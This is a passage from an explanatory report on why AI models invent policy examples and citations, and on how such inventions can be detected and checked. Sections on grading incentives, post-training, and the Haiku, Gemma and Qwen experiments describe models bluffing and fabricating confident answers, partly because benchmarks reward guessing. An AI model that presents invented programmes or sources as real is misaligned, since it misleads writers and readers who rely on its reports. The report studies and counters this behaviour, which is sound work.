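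All these questions have a real answer, so the test measures what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, not when no answer exists. It also measures recall, while many people now use assistants that search first. Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helped ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude abstain on made-up names, probably because the search found nothing, but they did not measure how often. They warn that a model may still hallucinate about a rare name when the search returns some matches, because it learned too little about that name in training, and that search may work less well outside English. A search for programmes of a certain type would nearly always return some pages, so the model would seldom have an empty result to help it abstain.

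### When the model has to supply the name

A false name in the question could raise or lower the measured rate. It can raise the rate because the user seems to vouch for the thing named. GPT-OSS 20B accepted many names that it could recognise as false when asked directly. A false name can also lower the rate if it looks wrong. In the software test, models accepted a misspelt package name only 14% of the time, but a correctly spelt, made-up JavaScript package 94% of the time.

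The request "Name three real city programmes that pay tenants to report empty flats" contains nothing that looks wrong. A model can answer with the most plausible-sounding name, or misdescribe a real programme to make it fit. A question about the Battle for Wagner doesn't allow the second kind of answer, so rates from PhantomBench may miss most of the misdescribed examples that a policy writer would receive.

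The legal questions with no correct article are closer to such a request, because the model had to supply the citation itself. It cited an article in 48.4% of its answers to these questions about the Saudi law. The wrong citations in that test generally named real articles but credited them with the wrong content. Models also cited a few articles repeatedly, including Article 13, on the duty to inform people, which they wrongly cited 12 times. Perhaps they reuse a handful of famous programmes in the same way when they answer policy questions. But the Saudi law has only 43 articles, so any number from 1 to 43 looks plausible, whereas an invented programme needs a name, a place and usually a story.

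In a larger sample, from software, Spracklen and colleagues examined 576,000 pieces of generated code in which the models had chosen the packages themselves. The same invented names often recurred, according to Dasu and colleagues' account of the study. If the same happens with policy programmes, getting the same name from an assistant twice would be very weak evidence that the programme exists. In Dasu and colleagues' own tests, models hallucinated in only 5% of responses to solvable requests, for instance by inventing a function where a standard one would have worked. Something real did fit those requests, so the figure doesn't show how often models invent when nothing fits.

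In one PhantomBench question, models must list the three entities most similar to a made-up term. Models hallucinated more on this and other open-ended questions than on questions about dates and places. But even this question supplies the made-up term. None of these tests requires models to name real policies, programmes or charities, so a policy writer couldn't apply any of their rates directly.

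### A test for policy examples

Proving that nothing fits is the hard part of such a test. Researchers can't search every council in the world, but they can check every member of a small group, such as the 50 US states. They could record ten features of each state's main programme in 30 policy areas, from housing to crisis response, which would take 1,500 records. Any two features make a possible request, such as one for a programme that sends out mobile crisis teams and puts a tenant representative on each. Ten features make 45 pairs, so 30 areas would yield up to 1,350 requests, and the records would show how many states satisfy each one.

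Some requests would have many matches, some one or two, and some none. The model would have to give the programme's name as well as the state, since a state's name alone wouldn't show whether the model had invented the programme. Researchers would run each request with and without web search, and with and without a sentence saying that "I don't know of one" is an acceptable answer.

They would also need to know what the model had learned. They could ask about each matching programme by name in several separate conversations, mixing true features with false ones so that a model can't pass by always agreeing. Abstaining was right if the model can't describe the programme, but the model over-abstained if it can reliably describe the programme after claiming to know of none.

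Two people who don't know which model wrote an answer would then put each named example into one of these groups:

| Result | What the checkers find |
|---|---|
| Correct | The programme exists and has both features |
| Misdescribed | The programme exists but lacks a feature that the answer credits to it |
| Invented | No such programme exists |
| Honest near match | The programme exists and the answer states what it lacks |
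| Labelled hypothetical | The answer makes clear that the case is imaginary |

Abstentions need the same check, because many of Jung and Gonen's contained a false claim. The results should include both the share of examples that are false and the share of answers with at least one false example, since one false example out of three can be enough to discredit a brief. With 300 requests that have no real match, a measured rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way. The true margin would be somewhat wider because requests from the same policy area are similar.

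To see how far the existing figures apply to policy examples, the researchers could also make up a programme to fit each request that has no match, then ask a second copy of the model when that programme began. If models accept the false programmes about as often as they invent their own, PhantomBench and the software test are a fair guide to how often models invent policy examples. If not, the difference would show whether those tests overestimate or underestimate the rate.

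State programmes are easier to find than most of what campaigners ask for, so the rates would probably understate how often models invent examples from small towns. A follow-up could have researchers telephone every council in one region. Charities would need a different method, because an official register can confirm that an organisation exists but seldom describes its projects in enough detail to show whether one fits.

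## Why models supply a name instead of admitting they have none

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and a plausible guess usually continues text better than an admission of ignorance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as a plain text-completer and gave it the opening "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". It continued with "Pickleball", although it did not recognise the name. Sentences that start this way nearly always name a sport next, so the model supplied one.

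When researchers put the same question to Haiku as an assistant, it apologised and answered that it could find no such sports figure. Post-training can therefore replace the guess with an admission, but it often doesn't, partly because common tests reward guessing and many requests are worded as if an example exists.

### Learning from text

Kalai and colleagues argued in September 2025 that a base model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. They published a later version in *Nature* in 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

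One argument starts from the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. A language model gives every possible statement a probability, so it can also be used to sort true statements from false ones, by accepting those it rates likely and rejecting the rest. If it sorts badly, it must also generate falsehoods.

Imagine a pile of statements. Half come from the training text, which is all true, and half are random picks from the plausible false statements. The model accepts a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

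err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a statement the model generates is false.
- **err_iiv** is the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly. The letters stand for "Is it valid?"
- **|V|** is the number of valid statements, including "I don't know".
- **δ** (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

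The proof adds up two kinds of sorting mistake. Every false statement that the model accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts a tenth of all false statements, it generates them at least a tenth of the time. If a well-calibrated model rejects true statements that make up a tenth of the training text, about a tenth of its output consists of statements it would reject. True statements can contribute at most |V|/|E| to that tenth, because each has such a low probability, and the rest is false. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up only half of the statements being sorted.

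Suppose the model sorts 20% of the pile wrongly, false statements outnumber valid ones by 100 to 1, and δ is 0.02. Then at least 37% of what it generates is false (2 × 0.20 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.37).

A second version of the bound covers answers to requests. It replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid answers to any request, divided by the smallest number of plausible false answers to any request. This fraction would be tiny for programme names, because combining just 200 towns with 50 stock titles gives 10,000 plausible names, of which perhaps a handful are real.

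Pretraining also tends to keep δ small. It penalises the model for giving low probability to the training text, and whenever δ is large, the model could reduce that penalty by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together.

Kalai and colleagues then apply the argument to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Their reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, the number of facts that appear once helps estimate how many never appeared. The errors come largely from facts that never appeared in training,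 and the model may well reproduce those that appeared once correctly.

The 20% figure is an approximation for very large amounts of text. The exact theorem subtracts a small term for lucky guesses and an allowance for chance that shrinks as the number of training statements grows. Assuming a perfectly calibrated model and 364 wrong dates for each birthday, I calculate a guaranteed minimum of about 18% for 100 million training statements, but under 8% for one million.

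Small local programmes resemble such facts, because few texts mention them and a model can't infer from a town's name whether the town pays tenants to report empty flats. But the theorem assumes that each question has a single correct answer, chosen at random. Housing policy is less random, since a city with many empty flats and a strong tenants' union is more likely to have such a scheme, and this gives a model some basis for guessing. A request for examples may also have several correct answers, or none. Kalai and colleagues don't estimate what share of municipal programmes appear only once, so the theorem gives no error rate for policy examples.

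Assuming error-free training text makes the model's task easier than it really is, because real text contains falsehoods, such as KPMG's case studies, that a model can learn to repeat. A more important limitation is that the bound applies to base models. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. It would imitate ordinary text poorly, with a large δ, but post-training can move a model toward that behavior. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for a finished assistant like ChatGPT or Claude.

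### Tests that reward guessing

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing beats admitting ignorance whenever p is above zero. Suppose a model faces 100 questions it doesn't know the answers to and has a 5% chance of guessing each answer correctly. Guessing would earn it about five points and produce about 95 false answers, while saying "I don't know" every time would earn it nothing.

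Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its instructions an admission might still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination. A developer who uses such scores to choose between two otherwise identical models will prefer the one that always guesses. Adding web search does not change this, because guessing still scores better whenever the search finds nothing. A penalty for wrong answers would change the incentive to guess.

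Human judgement can also encourage models to supply a name. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), citing earlier research, reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers train reward models to predict such ratings, so these models favour the same kind of answer.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) simulated a rater who never checks sources and sees only surface features of the citations, such as their number and format. The rater preferred post-trained models' answers to base models' answers in 86% of pairs, mainly because the post-trained models cited more. The base models hardly cited anything, so the rater was largely preferring some citations to none. Still, a rater like this would reward an invented programme as readily as a real one.

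It is harder to establish how much of the problem grading causes. Naboulsi objects that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them experimentally. Naboulsi tried to separate them by testing open models saved at successive stages of training. On questions about obscure but real sources, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. The starting figure is low partly because base models seldom cite anything.

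Most of the increase came at the first stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The odds of fabrication were 10 times those of the base models after this stage and 17 times after each of the two later stages, which trained the models on preferences or rewards. Much of the fabrication could therefore come from imitating answers that cite sources, without any reward for guessing. Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would increase most on obscure questions, but it did not. Naboulsi concludes that rewards may cause fabrication, but that proving it would require changing the rewards during training.

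This weakens a simple version of the grading argument, in which reinforcement learning teaches the model to bluff. Kalai and colleagues' broader version could still hold, since developers may also use benchmark scores to choose their example answers and decide which model to release.

Another reason to doubt that grading explains everything is that current models' hallucination rates on Artificial Analysis's test differ widely, even though their developers compete on many of the same benchmarks. Developers evidently have a lot of freedom to train a model to abstain, whatever the popular benchmarks reward.

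Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. An answer that names three programmes is treated the same whether one of them is false or all three are. The sorting also leaves out hedging, although "I think Norvale runs one, but check" is much safer for a policy writer than the same claim without the warning.

### Requests that take an example for granted

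A request to name three programmes assumes that three exist, so naming only one, or none, appears to disobey the instruction even when it is the only honest answer. In PhantomBench, models also went wrong more often when the question assumed that the made-up thing existed.

Programme names are also easy to imitate. Most combine a place, a purpose and a word like "scheme" or "initiative", so a model that has learned the pattern can produce a convincing name without having learned about any particular programme.

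Naboulsi measured how much the request itself matters by changing the wording while leaving the model unchanged. The experiment used 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine. A third had well-known sources, a third had obscure ones, and a third had no correct source at all. Each model answered every question in four versions:

- the question alone
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations
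- the question with a request for a long answer, but no mention of sources
- the question with a statement that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation

The nine post-trained models fabricated at least one citation in 34% of answers when given the question alone, 45% when asked for a long answer and 74% when asked for two citations. Answer length therefore explains only part of the increase. Naboulsi corrected these figures after finding that the automatic checks had accepted some false citations as real. Without the correction, the shares are 32%, 45% and 57%, a smaller but still large effect.

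Across all twelve models, including three base models, asking for two citations raised the average number per answer from 0.87 to 1.48. The share of answers containing any citation stayed at about two thirds. When Naboulsi controlled for the number of citations, the effect of the request became much smaller but did not disappear. Part of the danger in asking for several examples is therefore that each additional one is another chance to be wrong.

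The statement about uncertainty roughly halved the share of answers with any citation, to 32%. That is encouraging for anyone who adds "it's fine if you don't know of one" to a request, but some of the lost citations were real.

The three base models fabricated less when asked for citations, perhaps because they often ignored the instruction. A fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, fabricated more, so the effect may not require post-training. No version of the question asked for exactly one citation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of asking for sources from the effect of asking for two.

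All the models were open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, much less capable than today's leading assistants. If the pattern carries over to policy examples, asking a model to "name three programmes" will produce more false examples than asking the same model "do you know of any programmes?" on the same topic.

### Signals of what the model knows

A model may supply a false name even though its internal activity contains some sign that it lacks the knowledge. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such signs in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

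The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into many components, only a few of them active at a time. Some components were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, one was active on LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while another was active on an invented player called Wilson Brown and an invented song called "Turquoise Submarine".

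Ferrando and colleagues then changed these signals while the model was answering. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the smaller model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and removing it made the model decline far fewer. Without any changes, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when they strengthened the "known" signal. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

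The researchers found both signals in the base model, before it was trained as an assistant. Post-training seems to have linked an existing signal of familiarity to declining, so developers need not create that signal. However, when the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it still leaned towards "yes". Asking "are you sure?" may therefore be a poor check on a named programme, at least with small models like these.

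Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Components that promote a "can't answer" response appear to be active by default when a user addresses the assistant. When the model recognises a name or topic, "known answer" components suppress this default, and the model answers. Asked about Michael Jordan's sport, the model answered "Basketball" because these components suppressed the default. It declined to answer for Michael Batkin, since nothing suppressed the default. When the researchers activated the "known answer" components for Batkin, the model named seemingly random sports, including chess.

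This is only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" components was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many of the successful changes had to be very large. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa took a simpler approach in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (November 2026). They wrote 64 pairs of questions that differed only in a name, such as "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" and the same question about a made-up novel, *Starlight Reverie*. They subtracted the model's average activity on the real names from its average activity on the made-up ones to get an "abstention direction", a pattern of activity that they could add or remove.

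Adding this pattern in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, made the model abstain more often, and subtracting it made the model abstain less often. The unmodified model correctly identified the "Eco Tough-Guys" as a made-up baseball team. After the subtraction, the model placed the team in a league in its written reasoning and answered that the team's last no-hitter (a game in which the other side gets no hits) was on 15 June 2023. Random patterns of the same strength had no clear effect. But adding the abstention pattern also made the model decline questions it could have answered, so strengthening the pattern would not fully solve the problem. Itai and colleagues tested only two small models, on questions built the same way as those used to derive the pattern.

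Models can contain these warning signs and still answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before the first word of each response, they compared the model's strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention. The stronger tendency matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. On average, the tendency to answer was stronger for 27% of the questions that had no answer or lacked the information needed to find one.

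Components that promote answering generally acted in earlier layers of the models, and components that promote abstention acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision to answer. Moderately strengthening the abstention components cut unsupported answers by about a third, but the models then wrongly declined about 42% of answerable questions, up from 32%.

A small classifier that read the individual components did better, improving the accuracy of the decision by 12 percentage points and wrongly declining only 13% of answerable questions. The models' activity evidently contained information that their own decisions did not fully use.

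Naboulsi found something similar for citations. A classifier that used the activity of an 8-billion-parameter model distinguished fabricated citations from real ones with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on the same citations. A detector for invented policy examples might therefore need training on policy examples.

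### When a familiar name hides a gap

A model can recognise a name without knowing the requested fact about it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that other people wrote. When they asked the same question about their less famous co-author Josh Batson, the model said it could not confidently name a paper.

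Several "known answer" components were weakly active for Karpathy, and they partly suppressed the components that promote declining. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "known answer" components strongly enough, the model declined here too. The model probably recognised Karpathy's name and so answered without being able to identify his papers.

The same could happen if a campaigner asks which programme Vienna runs to reward tenants who report empty flats. Vienna is famous for its public housing, so a model might recognise the city and the subject without having learned of any such reward. It could then name one of Vienna's real housing programmes and add the reward to its description, just as the Karpathy answer gave a real paper the wrong author.

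A request for three cities that pay tenants contains no city or programme name. It gives the model only a familiar subject, and the model writes the programme's name after it has begun to answer. A warning that depends on recognising a name could therefore come too late. This is a guess, because Ferrando, Lindsey, Itai and their colleagues all studied these signals using questions that contained the name.

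## Checking whether an example is real and whether none exists

Signals inside a model may come too late to prevent an invented example, but once an answer names a programme, anyone can check whether the programme exists. The description needs checking too, because a real programme may lack the feature the writer needs. Showing that no city runs a programme with that feature is harder, since a search that finds nothing may have missed one.

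### Checking a name against sources

Suppose an assistant answers the request for programmes that pay tenants to report empty flats with this invented sentence: "The Tessel Bay Vacancy Reward has paid tenants for reporting empty flats since 2019." A checker first splits the sentence into parts that could each be false: the name, the place, the starting date, and the claims that the programme takes reports of empty flats, that the reports come from tenants, and that it pays for them.

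The next step is to look for a primary page from the body that runs or funds the programme, which might contain the rules for claiming the reward or the budget that pays for it. A newspaper article can lead to such a page but can't replace it, because the journalist may have repeated someone else's mistake. Searching for the programme's features as well as its name helps, because a search for a garbled name may not find the real programme.

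If the search leads to a page on the council's website about a "Vacant Homes Line" (also invented), the checker compares each part of the sentence with that page.

| Part of the answer | What the council's page contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Called the Vacancy Reward | The name "Vacant Homes Line" | Wrong name |
| In Tessel Bay | The city's own web address | Supported |
| Since 2019 | A launch date in March 2019 | Supported |
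| Takes reports of empty flats | A telephone number for reports | Supported |
| Takes them from tenants | An invitation to all residents | Supported, but broader |
| Pays for them | Nothing about payment | Unsupported |

The assistant has probably misdescribed a real programme. But the page might just omit the payment, so the writer should ask the housing office before dropping the example. If the search had found nothing similar, the programme would be unconfirmed, but that wouldn't prove the assistant invented it.

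A model with web search can do much of this checking, though not reliably. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 search for the names, dates and other details in a text and label each one as supported or not. To measure its mistakes, they rewrote Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 false details. The model caught 80.6% of these and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the details they had not changed.

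The model correctly labelled every inserted error it examined. It missed only errors in details it had skipped, which is a good reason to write out the parts of a claim before checking them. Newer models may do better, but facts about a council scheme are harder to confirm than facts from Wikipedia.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) tests a method that needs less computation for the last step, comparing a claim with a page. A second model reads the text and the source document, and a small classifier uses that model's internal activity to judge whether the document supports the text. The method scored 0.89 on the scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1.0. When each kind of task was scored separately, the average was 0.86. The combined test is easier because some kinds of task contain more errors than others. The method doesn't need access to the model that wrote the text, so it could check answers from any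 assistant. It can't detect errors in the source document.

### How citation checkers classify references

Commercial checkers apply similar steps to references. *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work* (Shmatko and Esau) describes the tool behind GPTZero's audits of consultancy reports. The tool extracts each reference and searches for it in GPTZero's own database, in bibliographic catalogues and on the web. It then compares the closest matches with the reference by title, authors, publisher, date, web address and DOI (a permanent identifier for publications).

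Titles that differ by one word may or may not refer to the same book. *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* are the same book, but "The Girl with the Golden Tattoo" is not *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo*, so the tool compares meaning as well as spelling. Programme names would need the same care, because a council may rename a pilot when it extends it, and neighbouring cities may run different schemes with nearly the same name.

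Fixed rules then assign the reference to one of five classes. In simplified form, they are:

| Class | Rule |
|---|---|
| Exists | The title and authors match a source, or the title and web address match and no authors are available to compare |
| Exists with minor issues | The source is identifiable, but a detail such as the year is wrong |
| Fake | The title or the authors do not match, or the reference is only a broken web address |
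| Unknown | Nobody could check it online, or it contains too little information |
| Unsure | None of the other rules applies |

GPTZero tested the tool on 98 difficult references from its earlier investigations. The tool caught 94.2% of the fakes, and 96.1% of the references it flagged as fake were fake. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged two of the 46 references that were not fake, or about 4%. It also wrongly flagged two of 419 real references from peer-reviewed papers, or 0.5%. It was worse at spotting real sources with minor errors, catching 45.5% of them in the difficult set.

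The low false-alarm rate may not hold for policy documents. Peer-reviewed papers mostly cite catalogued publications, whereas a brief may cite an uncatalogued source such as a council memo. In its KPMG investigation, GPTZero acknowledged that the tool flags any reference it can't verify online and therefore has a higher false-alarm rate than miss rate.

Other checkers use different criteria. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) audited 2,950 papers from computational linguistics conferences, with researchers looking up candidate references by hand. They counted a reference as hallucinated if they found no such work, or if they found a similar one but at least two key details, such as title, authors or page numbers, matched no reliable source. A reference with a real title but entirely wrong authors would be fake under GPTZero's rules but could pass this test.

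Neither rule works well for programmes, which have no authors or DOI. A checker would have to rely mostly on the name and the city, and both could match a real programme even if the claimed reward did not exist.

### Checks that need no outside source

A writer can also ask the model about its own example, most simply with a separate question such as "Does the Tessel Bay Vacancy Reward exist?" Jung and Gonen's PhantomBench results suggest that such direct questions often help, but that a "yes" is weak evidence that the example is real.

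The evidence on references is more complete because researchers have measured both kinds of mistake, missing defective references and flagging real ones. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) collected 2,526 references, some real and others with one of 14 kinds of defect, from an invented DOI to a title with one word changed. Without web access, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% of the defective references in the main test but also flagged 16.1% of the real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 5.0% of the real ones but caught fewer than half of the defective ones. Rewording the question changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

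Models are worse at judging sentences from their own long answers than from short ones. When Obeso and colleagues asked two Llama models whether a sentence from an earlier answer contained a hallucination, the models scored 0.81 to 0.89 on short trivia answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. So asking about a single programme is probably more useful than asking "Is anything in this briefing false?"

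Another method is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. If the model has learned a fact, the answers should agree, and if it is guessing, they should vary. Early versions compared the wording, which could mistake two phrasings of the same answer for disagreement. Semantic entropy, which researchers introduced in 2023, first groups answers that mean the same thing. If p is the share of answers in a group, then

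semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

where Σ means adding up over all the groups and ln is the natural logarithm. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of five answers about whether a bank's profit rose. Four confirm it and one contradicts it, so the entropy is −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2), or about 0.50. It would be zero if all five agreed.

Suppose a checker asks a model ten times when the Tessel Bay Vacancy Reward began. Five answers give 2019, three give 2017 and two deny that it exists. The entropy of these answers is 1.03 nats, which is a clear warning. The checker should test one fact at a time, because if it asks about the date and the payment together, answers that agree on the payment could look inconsistent just because their dates differ.

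Agreement between answers is weaker evidence than disagreement, since models can be consistently wrong and often repeat the same invented names. *PARALLAX* (2026) found that the probabilities models gave to the words of false and true answers were almost indistinguishable, with scores of 0.54 and 0.51 on two tests.

Semantic entropy also works less well after the first error. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured it on false claims by four small Qwen3 models. When several false claims came in a row, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later ones than on the first, and the later ones were nearly four times as common. In a list of three invented programmes, the second and third might therefore look more certain than the first. The pattern may differ in larger models.

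Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal signals, do better. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on text in which a model with web search had labelled the false names, dates and citations. Linear probes take a weighted sum of the signals, and a second type also adjusts the underlying model slightly through a small add-on called LoRA. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column shows the share of false details each method caught while wrongly flagging 10% of the supported ones.

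| Method | Score on short answers | Score on long answers | False details caught in long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.95 | 0.87 | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.98 | 0.90 | 72% |

The labels in the long answers came from the same kind of web check that missed a fifth of the inserted errors, so these figures are approximate. A more important limitation for policy examples is that the probes target false names, dates and similar details. Obeso and colleagues point out that in many errors all the names are real but the relationship between them is false. "Vienna pays tenants to report empty flats" would be such an error if Vienna does not pay them.

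They also tried using a probe to stop an answer when the risk looked high. Out of every 1,000 short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B normally gave about 212 right answers and 549 wrong ones. With the probe, it gave about 96 right and 95 wrong, so the probe stopped most of the wrong answers but also more than half of the right ones.

In *PARALLAX*, five methods that read a model's internal signals did little better than chance on every dataset, while two, DRIFT and SAPLMA, did consistently better. Both averaged about 0.88 on one of the tests across twelve models. Users of ChatGPT or Claude can't read those models' internal signals, but a probe trained on one open model was nearly as good at judging another model's text. A publisher could therefore run an assistant's answer through an open model to look for suspicious names.

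### How many flagged names are really invented

A check that catches most invented names can still raise many false alarms, because real names usually outnumber invented ones. If 100 of 1,000 programme names are invented, a check that flags 90% of the invented names and 5% of the real ones will flag 90 invented names and 45 real ones, so a third of its flags will be false alarms.

- Of the 100 invented names, it flags 90.
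- Of the 900 real names, it flags 45.
- That makes 135 flagged names, of which 90, or two thirds, are invented.
- Of the 865 names that it passes, 10 are invented, or about 1.2%.

A writer who deleted every flagged name would therefore lose 45 real precedents. Looking up the 135 flagged names by hand would keep those precedents and take far less time than looking up all 1,000.

The next table applies the same calculation to the error rates Kim and colleagues measured on references, again assuming that 10% of the references are false. All figures are percentages.

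| Checker | False references flagged | Real references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 5 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91 | 15 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92 | 16 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77 | 23 | 27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84 | 41 | 18 |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 97 | 48 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91 | 70 | 13 |
| Catalogue tool, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 4 | 75 |

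How often a model's flags are right depends heavily on how common false references are. If 2% of references are false, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a scientific conference, only about 16% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags would be right. That is the best result on this measure among the models without tools.

Looking things up helped GPT-5.1 catch more defects but also led to slightly more false alarms. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, although none of the databases covers everything. The two-stage system in the last row avoids this by checking references with a catalogue tool first and sending only the unclear cases to the language model. Its figures probably overstate how well it works, because Kim and colleagues developed the catalogue tool alongside the test.

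Published error rates can also go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of the real references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. The hosted service's behaviour had apparently changed under the same model name.

### Small programmes, other languages and repeated errors

A small programme may appear online only as a line in scanned council minutes, or not at all. GPT-5.1's mistake with the databases would do even more harm here, because no catalogue of municipal programmes exists. Kim and colleagues recommend sending a reference to a human reviewer if only one source lacks it, and flagging it automatically only if several sources lack it or the details conflict. For a programme, the reviewer can phone the city.

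New programmes pose a similar problem for checks that rely on the model's memory. When Kim and colleagues tested references to papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76%. The rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were trained on more recent text, hardly changed. But even their training data would not include a scheme that a city launched last month.

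A model's accuracy also depends on the language of the question. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model the same factual questions in five languages. It correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County in English and German, but gave wrong answers in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Methods for detecting false answers often lost much less accuracy than the answers did. However, classifiers trained only on English examples did poorly in other languages.

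A search in English may also miss a programme described only in Portuguese or Korean council papers. Jung and Gonen warn that assistants may wrongly abstain when something is real but too few pages mention it. Searching in the city's own language, with the words its officials would use for "vacant" and "reward", reduces this risk.

False reports cause the opposite problem, because a search can find them and seem to confirm the example. In 2024, researchers led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented a skin condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes. They posted two fake studies about it on a server for papers that have not been peer reviewed. Within weeks, according to Futurism's summary of a report in *Nature*, ChatGPT and Gemini were describing the condition as real.

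People then repeated the error. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* describes how three researchers in India cited the fake studies in a paper published in the journal *Cureus*, which later retracted it. Before the retraction, someone checking whether bixonimania was real would have found a peer-reviewed article with real authors. KPMG's false case studies spread similarly, through trade publications and chatbots.

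Search results increasingly include AI-generated text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) estimates that about one in five of the sources that AI search engines cite is AI-generated, including some on government websites. The estimate relies on a single commercial detector, and AI-generated text isn't necessarily false. But a government web address no longer guarantees that an official wrote the page.

The number of pages that mention a programme is therefore a poor test of whether it exists. If a campaign publishes the Tessel Bay example, a blogger repeats it and a news site cites the blogger, a search will find three pages, but all three depend on one answer from an assistant. A checker should trace each page back to its source and be suspicious if none is older than the campaign's leaflet. The council's budget or a reply from its housing office would be independent evidence.

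### When missing evidence justifies "no"

All these checks require the name of a programme. If a search finds no programme, the writer has to decide whether to conclude that none exists. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CROWN-QA, a test of how well models make that decision.

Their rule has two conditions. The evidence must be complete for whatever it covers, and it must cover everything the question asks about. The second condition means that the range of the question, S(q), must lie inside the range of the evidence, S(E). If both conditions hold and the thing is missing from the evidence, the answer is "no". Otherwise it is "unknown".

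In one of their examples, someone asks whether any paper at a conference, in any of its tracks, has "calibrated retrieval" in its title. None of the titles shown contains the phrase. The answer is "no" if those titles come from the official index of the whole conference, but "unknown" if they are the top 20 results of a keyword search or the complete index of the main track alone.

Most of the test consists of 2,500 pairs. The two versions in each pair have the same question and facts and differ only in how they describe the source. For example, one version calls a list of titles the conference's "master index" and the other calls it the "highlights digest". In half of the pairs, the weaker source is incomplete. In the rest, it is complete but covers something narrower than the question or otherwise different from it. A model that always answers "no" gets one version in every pair wrong,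 and so does a model that always answers "unknown".

Min and colleagues call an unjustified "no" over-closure and an unnecessary "unknown" under-closure. They tested three fairly small models with a plain instruction, then with the rule written out, and then with the rule and a request to reason step by step. The table gives percentages. A model choosing at random would get both halves right in 25% of pairs.

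| Model | Instruction | Over-closure | Under-closure | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Plain | 37.2 | 21.6 | 42.8 |
| | Rule | 26.9 | 13.2 | 60.0 |
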